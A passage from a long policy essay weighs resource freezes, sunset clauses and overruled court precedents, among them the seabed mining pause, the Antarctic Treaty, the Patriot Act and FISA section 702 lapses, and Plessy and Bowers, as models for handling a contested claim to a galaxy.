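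The areas reserved for developing countries are exposed too. Applications made outside the Convention overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of them, an area roughly the size of Austria. Nobody is working there, so no rival company is present to defend them.

Washington is also leasing seabed in American federal waters, where the Authority has no say because coastal states control the minerals off their own shores. One company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni (2026), *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). The 19 November auction covered waters off American Samoa and went ahead even though a judge had just thrown out the fisheries agency's approval (The Northern Miner (2026), *Court ruling clouds US seabed auction in South Pacific*). The government also plans a sale near the Northern Mariana Islands (Tomesco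 (2026), *US opens vast Pacific seabed to mining*). These leases do not break the international pause, but the price suggests that the seabed is still a speculative investment.

### When a freeze holds

A country has a reason to respect a freeze as long as it would gain less by breaking it than it would lose. Let G be the gain from breaking the freeze, P the loss that the other parties could impose in return, and d the chance that they would notice. The freeze holds while

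G < dP.

In Antarctica, G has been close to zero, because nobody knows of a deposit worth mining under the ice. Inspection keeps d high for anything as visible as a mine. P is also high, because every country with the means to mine there belongs to the treaty and would risk its own stations, research and standing by mining.

On the seabed, G is small but rising, at least as The Metals Company and its investors see it. Detection is easy because the company applies in public. P is the weak term, since the United States never accepted the rules and the Authority has little to take away from the country. Members could still hurt the company by cancelling its contracts or refusing to process its metal, but so far they have not.

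The formula also shows that a low value protects a freeze only temporarily. Suppose a country would gain 1 unit today by breaking a freeze, the others could impose a loss of 20, and they would notice half the time. The freeze fails once the gain passes 10. If the gain grows by 10 percent a year, that takes about 24 years. Perfect inspection raises the limit to 20 but adds only 7 years. If the gain doubles every year, as it might when AI and robots build the industry, the freeze lasts a little over 3 years, and perfect inspection adds 1. Parties therefore have to agree on what happens next while the gain is still small. Antarctica's governments did this when they banned mining before anyone had found anything to mine. The Authority has existed since 1994 and is still drafting its rules.

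Governments also keep promises for reasons that the formula leaves out, such as habit and the wish for others to keep theirs. Those reasons may explain much of Antarctica's success, but its record is too short to show that a similar hold would be safe enough for a galaxy. In the earlier model, a hundred-year hold was worth having only if the risk of breakout stayed below about one in 1,700 a year. If Antarctica's risk were one in 100 a year, the treaty would still have had a 52 percent chance of lasting its first 65 years without a breakout. A hundred-year hold with that risk would have a 63 percent chance of failing.

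### Freezing a claim to a galaxy

Clause 1(c) is the most useful part of Article IV for contested values. People who abhor the servant-makers may refuse to negotiate with them because negotiating looks like approval. Under a similar clause, they could sign the same agreement without conceding that the servant-makers deserve anything. Clause 1(b) could protect views that few people hold today. The United States could keep a basis of claim without making a claim, and an agreement could similarly preserve the right to request a share later on behalf of a value system with no organised followers.

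The rule that nothing done during the freeze counts would remove the reason to rush, which led traders to send so many slave ships to Charleston before 1808. If the servant-makers created a billion servants, the new minds would add nothing to their claim, just as Emilio Palma's birth added nothing to Argentina's. The judges could fix each group's voting strength at its level on the day the freeze began. But the rule should cover only the size of a claim. A moral inquiry needs new evidence, so what observers learn from a few hundred licensed servants has to count when the judges decide whether making servants is wrong.

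Judges would also need every group capable of launching spacecraft to join before launches became worthwhile. As the American route shows, an outsider can ignore a freeze for decades without harming anyone, until the resource becomes worth taking. Inspectors would have to work at the launch sites, because nobody could inspect most of the reachable galaxies after settlers arrived.

The servant-makers may be too weak to break the freeze themselves. In that case the danger is that stronger groups will take the share on hold, as mining companies now propose to do with the reserved seabed. A galaxy held for an unpopular group needs guards who lose something if anyone else takes it. Giving all groups a similar share on hold would help, because each would then have a reason to defend the principle that nobody may take these shares.

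Antarctica is a poor model for ending a hold. Article IV has kept the peace partly because it contains no procedure for deciding who is right, and the Madrid Protocol bars its tribunals from ruling on the claims. All seven claims remain after 67 years. Governments can accept this because they lose little by waiting. The servant-makers, however, would be waiting for an answer, and a hold that never produced one would in effect exclude the values.

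Requiring unanimity makes this worse. If 20 groups must all agree to release a share, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing even after the inquiry has found the view acceptable, the chance that all agree is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. In the model of a hold, this cuts the chance that an acceptable view gets its share from 60 percent to about 22 percent. The highest breakout risk at which holding beats exclusion falls from 5.8 percent to 1.4 percent. If 15 votes out of 20 were enough, refusals at that rate would almost never block a release.

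One advantage of a veto is that it also stops mistaken approvals. When the inquiry wrongly approved 5 percent of abhorrent views, holding was barely better than exclusion, and a few stubborn objectors could prevent some of those errors. But unless the objectors could tell good views from bad, they would block both, and a group that could reliably tell them apart would be more useful on the inquiry itself.

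## Sunset clauses: do temporary measures end?

The Antarctic Treaty never requires its members to decide who owns the land. Lawmakers who want a decision to come up again can add a sunset clause, which ends a measure on a set date unless someone renews it. If the exclusion of the servant-makers had such a clause, the other groups would have to vote for it again to keep it.

### Five details of an expiry clause

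Two sunset clauses with the same date can work differently, depending on what happens if nobody acts, who must act to prevent that, how large a majority they need, and what they know when they vote.

The default matters most, because doing nothing is easy. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president must normally all agree to pass a law. Suppose each is as likely as not to want a certain law to continue, and each decides independently. If the law is permanent, repealing it takes all three, so it ends one time in eight. If the law expires unless renewed, renewing it takes all three, so it ends seven times in eight. The true gap is smaller, because real politicians bargain and follow their parties. Underhill and Ayres (2022) argue in *Sunsets Are for Suckers* that an expiry date also shifts the burden of persuasion to the people who want to keep the law.

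A higher required majority strengthens whichever default the drafters chose, expiry or continuation. If changing the default outcome takes a two-thirds vote, a minority can block the change.

Legislators must reconsider a law before anyone has learned much if its expiry date is early, or after people have arranged their lives around it if the date is late. Some drafters therefore use a conditional sunset, under which the law's survival depends on the result of an evaluation.

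### Jefferson's nineteen years

In a letter to James Madison from Paris in September 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and every law should expire after 19 years. He started from the principle that the earth belongs to the living, and applied it first to public debt. If one generation could borrow without limit and leave the debt to its children, he reasoned, the land would in effect belong to the dead. He then used French mortality tables to work out how long a generation stays in the majority. Half of the adults alive on a given day would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He wrote that enforcing a constitution or law for longer is "an act of force and not of right", a passage MacAskill quotes in an essay for Forethought.

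Jefferson foresaw the objection that a later generation can repeal any law it dislikes. He answered that this would be enough only if the majority could always get its way. In practice, he argued, the people cannot all assemble, they are represented unequally and sometimes corruptly, factions take over public councils, and every proposal meets obstacles. He concluded that a law with a time limit is "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal".

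Madison tactfully rejected the idea in his reply of February 1790. He argued that a constitution rewritten every 19 years would never gain the respect that comes with age. Renewing it would stir up factions, and a late renewal would leave the country without a government. He also thought debts could be fair to people not yet born, since later generations would enjoy the independence won in the Revolutionary War. He worried most about ordinary laws expiring, because most property rights rest on them. As the expiry date approached, owners could not be sure of keeping what they had, property would lose value, and those who wanted to revive the old rights would fight those who wanted new ones.

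Madison thought that living people consent to old laws by not opposing them. He added that without this tacit assent even majority rule would collapse, since nobody born after its adoption would be bound by it until they had personally agreed.

His worry about property is a good reason not to put an expiry date on shares that groups have already received and settled. It is a weaker reason not to put one on a decision to refuse a group a share, provided nobody else has taken that share. Tacit assent also makes sense only where people can object and have their objections counted, so the silence of a group that has lost its vote along with its share does not show assent.

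Jefferson's number depends on how quickly people die and are replaced. The same calculation for a rich country today would give about thirty years. If nobody died and nobody new arrived, the original majority would last forever and the law would never expire. If a population of digital minds doubled every year, newcomers would be half of it after one year, so by Jefferson's reasoning its laws would expire every year, and the servant-makers could shorten their own exclusion by making servants.

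### An interim agreement for satellites

MacAskill's proposal in that Forethought essay is milder than Jefferson's. He fears that people will use AGI to make commitments that bind indefinitely, so he wants every major new law or institution to include a clause requiring reauthorisation after perhaps 20 years. He thinks the case for this is strongest where people lack the wisdom to know the right answer, such as in deciding the rights of AIs and the use of resources in space.

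He also suggests that the term could run in "subjective" time, ending after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation. Digital minds might get through centuries of argument in a year, so a law that lasted 20 calendar years would be ancient by their standards. But a group with enough machines could deliberately rush through the computation to end the term early, which it could not do with a calendar term.

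MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Governments set it up in 1964 under interim agreements, which gave Comsat, an American company, 61 percent of the shares and the job of managing the system. MacAskill thinks other countries joined partly because the terms were temporary. Negotiations over definitive agreements began in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973. They capped any one member's vote at 40 percent.

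Intelsat is a good precedent for accepting unfair terms for a while, but its interim agreements were not sunset clauses of the kind MacAskill recommends. They set a date for negotiations but stayed in force until definitive agreements replaced them. If the talks had failed, Comsat would have kept its position and the network would have continued on the American terms. The terms probably improved because dozens of countries had joined by then and the United States wanted to keep them, which gave them leverage that an excluded group would not have.

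### What became of the Patriot Act's expiring powers

The longest argument over whether sunsets work has been about American counterterrorism law. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many members were uneasy about its new surveillance powers and agreed to them partly because sixteen of its provisions would expire at the end of 2005.

According to the Federalist Society, Congress first gave itself until 10 March 2006 to consider changes. It then renewed all sixteen provisions, amended some to answer critics, and made fourteen permanent. The two that still had an expiry date allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect who changes phones, and government demands for business records (section 215). Congress put the same date on a "lone wolf" provision from 2004, which allowed surveillance of foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to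 any group. After further extensions, all three were due to end on 27 May 2011 (Smith 2011, *USA PATRIOT Act Expiring Provisions*). Congress extended them again, to June 2015.

Fourteen out of sixteen is weak evidence that the sunset failed, because many of the fourteen had attracted little criticism, and a review that keeps an acceptable power has worked. Berman (2013) makes a stronger case in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*. She argues that the expiry dates failed to produce serious reassessment because supporters misjudged how the world would change before those dates and overlooked how far the president dominates counterterrorism policy. She also finds that the sunsets made harsh measures easier to pass without removing them later, since lawmakers who worried about civil liberties insisted on the sunsets and then felt able to vote for the laws.

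A small calculation shows when that cost outweighs the benefit. Suppose an unjust exclusion has a 30 percent chance of passing if it is permanent, and a 50 percent chance if it expires every 20 years. Over a century the permanent version causes 30 years of exclusion on average (0.3 × 100). If each renewal succeeds 90 percent of the time, the temporary version causes

0.5 × 20 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) ≈ 41 years.

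The sunset clause has made matters worse. It does better than the permanent version only if each renewal is less than about 74 percent likely to succeed.

Sunset clauses looked more effective after Berman wrote. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was using section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress argued for two years without changing the law. The three powers then expired for one day in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Amendments to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2016), before Congress limited them and extended them to 15 December 2019. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* argues that without the deadline, the debate would have dragged on and the bulk collection might have survived.

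After one more short extension, the House and Senate failed to agree, and the three powers lapsed on 15 March 2020. Congress has not revived them, although the government can still use them in investigations that began before they lapsed. So the most disputed powers did end, more than 18 years after the first two became law.

Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, compares these powers with a law that had no expiry date. In 2001 Congress authorised military force against those responsible for the September attacks. Presidents later used it against groups that did not exist in 2001, such as al-Shabaab in Somalia. Lauenroth argues that an expiry date would have led to a narrower law. Nobody can test this, but the comparison is a fair reply to Berman, who weighs sunsets against the hope that Congress would have refused the harsh law altogether.

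### What the studies find

Underhill and Ayres tested part of Berman's claim, that sunsets win votes. In autumn 2019 they asked 1,639 American adults to read a description of a proposed law and rate their support for it. The laws dealt with drug overdoses or the health of patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Each had a liberal, conservative or neutral slant, and an ordinary sunset, a conditional one or none. That made 18 versions, with about 90 readers each.

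Sunsets raised liberals' support for conservative laws, but did not raise support overall. They also made liberals more confident that the sponsors meant well and that a later Congress would change a law that failed. Conservatives showed no similar response to liberal laws with sunsets. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect. After seeing the results, they guessed that liberals may care more about evidence or be readier to compromise. The experiment covered only two health topics at one moment in American politics, which is a narrow basis for a general rule about liberals. It also surveyed ordinary people, while Berman's argument is about legislators. Underhill and Ayres do cite a study of Congress, by Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel, which found that bills with sunsets were more likely to pass.

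If the asymmetry is real, it matters for how groups divide the future. Groups that expect to learn something would give up a permanent veto in exchange for a review date, and groups certain of their views would accept that concession without making one in return. The first groups would then agree to more and more exclusions that the second did not intend to end.

In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, the legal scholar Bar-Siman-Tov studied temporary laws in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. He found that most of them expired, contrary to the common assumption that such laws rarely end. Their share of all legislation rose from 3.49 percent in the first Knesset to 15.41 percent in the nineteenth. But legislators seldom used them as experiments to learn from, as theorists recommend.

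Both findings make sense if many temporary laws deal with passing problems, since nobody fights to renew a law that has outlived its purpose. The figures are therefore weak evidence about exclusions, where one group still wants in and another still wants to keep it out. In the best-known Israeli case, by contrast, the Knesset passed a one-year measure in 2003 that prevented most Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza who married Israeli citizens from gaining residency in Israel, and kept renewing it for 18 years. In July 2021 a renewal failed on a tied vote of 59 to 59, but the interior minister told officials to go on treating applications much as before, and the Knesset passed a new version the following March.

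In 1976 Colorado passed one of the first American state sunset laws for government agencies. Many states followed, but enthusiasm had faded by the 1990s and several repealed their laws. *An Iridescent Sunset* (2025), by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt, uses about 60 years of state data to estimate the laws' economic effects. According to Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute, real output per person was about 27 percent higher, or roughly $9,000, within ten years of adoption, and the gains tapered off after about five years. When the researchers excluded states without a close match for comparison, the average effect became much smaller, and some groups of states did worse after adopting a sunset law.

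The larger figure is hard to believe. A 27 percent rise over ten years means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year, which would more than double the usual rate, and reviewing a few licensing boards could not do that. Some of the states probably had other reasons to grow. More usefully, the study finds that early reviews removed a backlog of low-value agencies, while later ones became routine as agencies learned to survive them. Quandt concludes that lawmakers must make the threat of expiry believable by requiring a real vote, refusing automatic extensions and making continuation burdensome.

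### The surveillance law that lapsed

A much larger surveillance power has now lapsed too. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from phone and internet companies without a court order for each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. They also collect messages between those targets and Americans, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search these without a warrant. Congress created the power in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

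Those renewals had some effect. In 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's internal rules for searching Americans' data into law. The bureau's searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Some of that fall probably came from changes the bureau made before the vote, while it was seeking renewal.

The 2024 extension ran for two years. In the spring of 2026 Congress passed two short extensions, the second until 12 June (Brennan Center, *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027*). Another extension failed a procedural vote in the Senate on 5 June, when seven Republicans joined the Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). On 11 June the House rejected a further short extension by 218 votes to 198, and the law expired the next day.

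Privacy was only part of the reason. Members of both parties had long wanted a warrant requirement, and 19 Republicans voted against the extension. But many Democrats who supported the programme voted no because President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official with no background in intelligence, to run the intelligence agencies temporarily. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) that giving Pulte the power was like handing a machine gun to a five-year-old. Viviani (2026) reported in *Trump won't back FISA renewal unless Save America Act passed too* that, three days after the lapse, Trump said he would not back a renewal unless Congress also passed an unrelated bill on voting.

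Collection continued. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the programme's procedures for up to a year at a time, and it had reportedly done so in March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders and directives remain in force until their own expiry dates. Companies must still hand over data, and the law still protects them from lawsuits over it. Some members of Congress feared that companies would refuse, and Himes said nobody had tested the theory in court. But in 2008, after a forerunner of section 702 had expired, the surveillance court ruled that directives issued before the expiry still bound the companies.

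The law lapsed almost six months ago. In November three senior officials, including the attorney general and the head of the CIA, asked Congress to restore it. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Himes and Senator Mark Warner want to renew it before newly elected members take their seats in January. Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms and says he has never felt so close to winning them. One plan is to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. In *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), Demand Progress and 26 other groups urged leaders not to do this. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November, and the law had still not been restored in early December.

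If Congress does nothing, the existing approval runs out on 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Two senior senators have asked the administration to prepare an executive order that would fill the gap if necessary.

An expiry date can end even a power that officials call vital. The delay before it takes effect helped. Supporters of section 702 had warned for years that the country would lose a vital tool overnight, but members could vote no knowing that collection would continue until March. The same delay makes the lapse a weak test, since nobody has yet had to do without the programme. The lapse may also prove temporary. Section 702's forerunner expired in February 2008, and Congress replaced it with section 702 within five months.

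The vote also had little to do with whether the programme is justified. Once a lapse is a serious possibility, anyone whose vote is needed can demand something unrelated in return. This gives judges who have excluded a creed that endorses torture a reason not to set an expiry date on the exclusion, since at every renewal some faction could withhold its vote and demand, for example, a galaxy.

### Emergencies that never end

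Presidents can easily extend a national emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after one year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Congress passed the Act because many old emergencies were still in effect, including one that Franklin Roosevelt declared in 1933.

The oldest emergency still in force under the National Emergencies Act dates from November 1979, when Iranian students took American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but by November 2025 presidents of both parties had renewed the emergency 46 times, mostly to keep sanctions in place. Presidents have declared more than eighty emergencies under the Act, and about half are still in force.

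The clause sets a short term and makes expiry the default, but the president, who holds the power, can renew it with a signature. Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but it ignored this duty for decades. It could originally end an emergency by a vote of both houses. A 1983 Supreme Court decision made such votes ineffective, so Congress changed the rule, and the president can now veto the result. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and they lacked the two-thirds majority to override him. Congress has only once ended an emergency despite a president's reluctance, in 2023, when Joe Biden signed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency a month before he had planned to.

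### Three temporary exclusions

The Czech case is the closest to an exclusion judgment, because lawmakers excluded people for having served the old regime. In October 1991 the parliament of Czechoslovakia barred former officers and collaborators of the Communist secret police, along with senior party officials, from high posts in government, the army, state companies and public broadcasting. The lustration law, as it was called, was to last five years, which was meant to be long enough to protect the new democracy. The country split in 1993, and both halves inherited the law. Slovakia barely enforced it and let it expire at the end of 1996. The Czech parliament extended it to 2000 and then indefinitely, both times overriding the veto of President Václav Havel, who had been a political prisoner under the old regime. Both countries had the same sunset clause, so the clause cannot explain the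 different outcomes. The Czech law survived because its supporters had the votes to extend it. It covers fewer people of working age each year, however, because it exempts everyone born after 1 December 1971.

Quebec's law of June 2019 forbids teachers, police officers, prosecutors and some other public employees to wear religious symbols at work, which in practice affects mainly Muslim women who wear headscarves. To shield the law from the courts, the province used section 33 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which lets a legislature override certain rights for five years at a time, so that voters get an election before each renewal. Quebec renewed the override in 2024, and opponents took their case to the Supreme Court of Canada. If a future legislature let the override lapse, the ban would remain law and a court would decide whether it violated religious freedom. An expiry date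 like this can work. In 1988 Quebec used section 33 to protect a rule that allowed only French on outdoor commercial signs. It let that override lapse in 1993 and allowed other languages, as long as French was the most prominent. A United Nations committee had criticised the rule that year, and many Quebecers had lost interest in the dispute. The religious symbols law was still popular with the majority when its override came up for renewal.

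The temporary ban on commercial whaling restricts a use of resources rather than a group, though a few countries felt singled out. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Members agreed to keep the decision under review, and "by 1990 at the latest" to assess its effects on whale stocks and consider other limits. Scientists developed a cautious method for calculating safe catches, and the chair of the scientific committee resigned in 1993 because the Commission would not adopt it. The Commission accepted the method in principle the next year but has never used it to set a catch. The 1982 decision does not end the ban if the review never happens, and changing it takes three-quarters of the votes. Japan's last attempt, in 2018, got 27 votes for and 41 against. By then many members had come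 to oppose killing whales at any catch level, and better counts of whales could not change that. Norway had lodged a formal objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the Commission in 2019. The outcome may well be good for whales, but the promise of a review turned out to mean very little for anyone who had accepted the pause because of it.

### When lapse is a real possibility

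Set side by side, the cases show how much depends on the default and on who can renew.

| Measure | What happens if nobody acts | Who decides on renewal or change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourteen Patriot Act powers | They end | Congress and president | Permanent since 2006 |
| Three other surveillance powers | They end, except in existing investigations | Congress and president | Lapsed in 2020 after several renewals |
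| Section 702 | It ends, but existing orders run for up to a year | Congress and president | Lapsed in June 2026 |
| US national emergencies | They end | President alone | About half still in force |
| Lustration, Czech Republic | It ends | Parliament | Permanent since 2000 |
| Lustration, Slovakia | It ends | Parliament | Lapsed in 1996 |
| Quebec's override for religious symbols | The override ends, the ban stays | Provincial majority | Renewed in 2024 |
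| Whaling moratorium | It continues | Three-quarters of members voting | Still in force |
| Intelsat's interim agreements | They continue | Member governments | Replaced in 1973 |

Temporary measures end when they expire by default and renewing them requires the agreement of people who do not benefit from them. Congress let section 702 lapse because renewal needed votes from some of the president's opponents. The Czech and Quebec majorities renewed their own exclusions, and the people they had excluded were too few to stop them. Renewing an exclusion should therefore require more than a majority of the groups that divided up the excluded group's share. Judges could also require the consent of some groups that gained nothing from the exclusion, or of a majority of people chosen by lot.

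Each measure should also need its own vote to be renewed. Bundling a renewal into a larger bill lets lawmakers renew a measure they would not defend on its own, which is why opponents of section 702 fight to keep it out of the defence bill. Congress did something similar in 2017, when it set many individual tax cuts to expire in 2025. The expiry date lowered the law's projected cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Critics said that lawmakers were hiding the true cost and would later extend the cuts, and in 2025 Congress made most of them permanent. Short extensions have the same effect as bundling, because each one seems too small to fight over. Judges could allow one short extension and then require a full vote.

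It is harder to decide what an excluded value system should get when its exclusion ends. If the servant-makers received their galaxy whenever the others failed to renew the exclusion, a deadlock would give it to them regardless of the merits of their views. In the model of a hold, that is the same as a breakout. Suppose the exclusion comes up for renewal every 20 years, and each vote has a 5 percent chance of failing because of an unrelated quarrel. After four votes, the chance of an accidental award is about 19 percent, far above the 5.8 percent at which holding stops being better than exclusion. To stay below that threshold, each vote would need less than a 2 percent chance of failing this way. An exclusion should therefore expire into a hold, with the share still set aside and the question open again. The groups that had been using the share would have to stop, which gives them a reason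 to resume negotiations. They could stop using money or an unsettled galaxy, but not a galaxy full of inhabitants.

The hold then needs its own way to end, or it will last indefinitely, as in Antarctica. Judges could borrow a rule from international trade. Before 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because adopting it took everyone's agreement. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO), a ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it. Similarly, once the inquiry had approved the view, judges could release a share unless three-quarters of the groups voted against release within a year. The stray refusals that make unanimity so hard to reach would then almost never block an acceptable view.

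If the inquiry approves too many abhorrent views, the automatic release puts its mistakes into effect, so the rule suits only an inquiry with a strict standard. Opponents would also have a reason to attack the inquiry. The United States could not block rulings at the WTO, so it blocked the appointment of appeal judges, and by December 2019 too few remained to hear appeals. Rules that protect the inquiry are therefore as important as the sunset date.

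The wind-down under section 702 is a better model for the few hundred licensed servants than a sudden end. Judges could grant the licence for 20 years and renew it only after seeing the observers' reports. If it expired, the makers would lose the right to create more servants, but those already alive would keep their homes, their freedom to leave and, for as long as they wanted it, their work.

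## Appeals and overruled precedents

A sunset clause reopens a decision on a fixed date, even if nobody has anything new to say. A court ruling has no end date, but a later court can overrule it if somebody asks and gives a good enough reason. If the other groups treated the exclusion of the servant-makers like a court ruling, they would never have to renew it, but the servant-makers could challenge it.

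### Settled, but open to challenge

Under stare decisis, Latin for "to stand by things decided", a court presumes that its earlier rulings were right and follows them in similar cases. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Supreme Court says it needs a "special justification", or at least strong grounds, to overrule one of its constitutional decisions, and that disagreeing with the old reasoning is not enough.

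The justices usually weigh five factors: how well the earlier court reasoned, whether lower courts can apply its rule consistently, whether the rule fits the Court's other decisions, whether people now understand the facts differently, and how much a reversal would harm those who have relied on the ruling. The Court has never said how much each factor counts.

The presumption lets people plan, and it saves judges from arguing every question again. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that in most matters it is more important that a rule "be settled than that it be settled right". He made an exception for the Constitution, because Congress can easily correct a misreading of an ordinary law but not of the Constitution. Constitutional amendments have overturned only five Supreme Court decisions. By the same reasoning, judges who exclude a value system should be more willing to reconsider if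 nobody else can correct them.

Some lawyers doubt that the presumption restrains anybody. Hoyer (2026) notes that its status as law is unclear, since the Court has sometimes called it a policy judgment. A legal blog at the magazine Reason argues that it will not stop justices who think a precedent is badly wrong and does serious harm. The legal scholar Michael Gentithes found that "poor reasoning" has become an "ever-present justification" for trying to overturn a ruling, as reported in Good Morning America's *After Roe ruling, is 'stare decisis' dead?*. If poor reasoning alone is enough, the presumption restrains judges very little, because those who would have decided a case differently usually think the reasoning was poor.

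### How often the Supreme Court changes its mind

Schultz, in *The Supreme Court has overturned precedent dozens of times in the past*, counted 145 reversals of constitutional precedents between 1789 and 2020, equal to just under 0.6 percent of the Court's 25,544 opinions and judgments after oral argument. But that total includes non-constitutional cases. Epstein, Landes and Liptak (2015), in *The Decision to Depart (or Not) from Constitutional Precedent*, report that 36.7 percent of the Court's cases since 1946 were constitutional. If the same share held for its whole history, the reversals would equal about 1.5 percent of constitutional cases.

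Counts of overruled decisions differ because justices do not always announce that they are overruling a case. The Government Publishing Office's *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014) notes that readers must sometimes deduce an overruling from later cases. Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* uses the Library of Congress list, which includes a case only if a majority overruled it explicitly or in equivalent language. By that standard, 236 of the Court's 29,202 rulings up to its 2024 term overturned an earlier decision. The overturned decisions had stood for about 29 years on average, and ten had stood for at least a century.

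An excluded group would care more about its chances of success once it had asked for reconsideration. Epstein and her colleagues studied 628 decisions from 2005 to 2013 and found 558 instances in which a brief attacked an earlier ruling or defended one against attack. The Court overruled 22 of the challenged rulings, or 3.9 percent. In total, it overruled, criticised, limited or found a reason not to apply 154 of them, or 27.6 percent, and it rarely did any of this without being asked.

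Criticism from lower-court judges predicted departures from precedent better than whether the ruling was constitutional did, despite what Brandeis said. Epstein and colleagues add that lawyers who expect courts to be more flexible about the Constitution will bring weaker challenges, which could hide a real difference.

Courts weaken many precedents before overruling them. In 1935 the Supreme Court held that a president could not fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, a regulatory agency, without cause. In later cases it undercut that ruling's reasoning and refused to extend it. The Court overruled the 1935 decision by 6 votes to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), and the majority thought hardly anything was left of it by then. *A President Unbound*, in the California Law Review, argues that the majority gave stare decisis little weight, if any.

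### Fifty-eight years and seventeen years

In 1890 Louisiana required railways to carry Black and white passengers in separate cars. A committee of Black and mixed-race citizens in New Orleans arranged for Homer Plessy to sit in a white car and for a detective to arrest him. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) the Supreme Court upheld the law by 7 votes to 1. The majority wrote that if Black people took separation as a mark of inferiority, this was only because they chose to see it that way. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, writing that "our Constitution is color-blind".

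The US Supreme Court rejected segregation in public schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, 58 years after *Plessy v. Ferguson* had allowed "separate but equal" facilities. The case combined lawsuits by families in four states, represented by lawyers from the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) under Thurgood Marshall. The NAACP had prepared for it by bringing smaller cases that held states to the promise of equal facilities. In 1950, for example, the Court found that a new law school for Black students in Texas could not match the University of Texas. After several such rulings, the "separate but equal" rule fitted badly with the Court's other decisions.

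Understanding of the facts had changed too. Psychologists testified that segregation made Black children feel inferior. The justices accepted this, rejecting a specific claim that the *Plessy* majority had relied on. The federal government had also told them that segregation was damaging the country's reputation during the Cold War. The Court's membership had changed as well. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, who had been reluctant to overrule *Plessy*, died in 1953, and his successor, Earl Warren, secured a unanimous decision.

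Harlan's dissent in Plessy preserved the argument against segregation. A colleague remembered Marshall reading it aloud to raise his own spirits, though Warren's opinion in Brown did not cite it. But Harlan did not defend equality consistently. In 1899 he wrote the Court's opinion allowing a Georgia county to close its Black high school while it kept funding one for white girls.

Southern states had relied on *Plessy* when they built two school systems. In 1955 the Court gave them time, ordering desegregation "with all deliberate speed". Nearly ten years after *Brown*, only about 1 percent of Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children.

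The second reversal took 17 years. In 1982 police in Atlanta arrested Michael Hardwick in his bedroom for having oral sex with another man, an offence that carried up to 20 years in prison. The prosecutor did not pursue the charge, but Hardwick challenged the law. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986) the Court ruled against him by 5 votes to 4. Justice Byron White called the claim that American tradition protected such conduct "at best, facetious". Justice Lewis Powell, whose vote had decided the case, said in 1990 that he had probably made a mistake.

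In 1998 police in Houston arrested John Lawrence and Tyron Garner under a similar Texas law. Lawyers from Lambda Legal, a gay rights organisation, took the case to the Supreme Court. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003) six justices ruled for the two men, and five of them voted to overrule *Bowers*.

Justice Anthony Kennedy listed what had changed since *Bowers*. The number of states with such laws had fallen from 25 to 13, and those states seldom enforced them. Two of the Court's later decisions had undermined the ruling, and historians had shown that its account of American tradition was wrong. He found that nobody had relied on the ruling in a way that would make reversal harmful. Kennedy also cited a 1981 European judgment against such laws, so some of his evidence predated *Bowers*. He adopted the reasoning of Justice John Paul Stevens's 1986 dissent and wrote that it should have decided the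 case then.

The people these rulings harmed could bring the challenges themselves, which some kinds of exclusion would prevent. Even so, Plessy died in 1925 with his conviction intact, and Hardwick died in 1991, both before the rulings against them were overruled.

### When revision takes a right away

In *Roe v. Wade* (1973) the Supreme Court held, 7 to 2, that the Constitution protects a woman's right to an abortion until the fetus could survive outside the womb. Opponents never accepted the ruling, and the federal government asked the Court to overrule it five times in the decade before *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992). The government asked again in *Casey*, where the justices kept the core of the right but replaced the rules for applying it.

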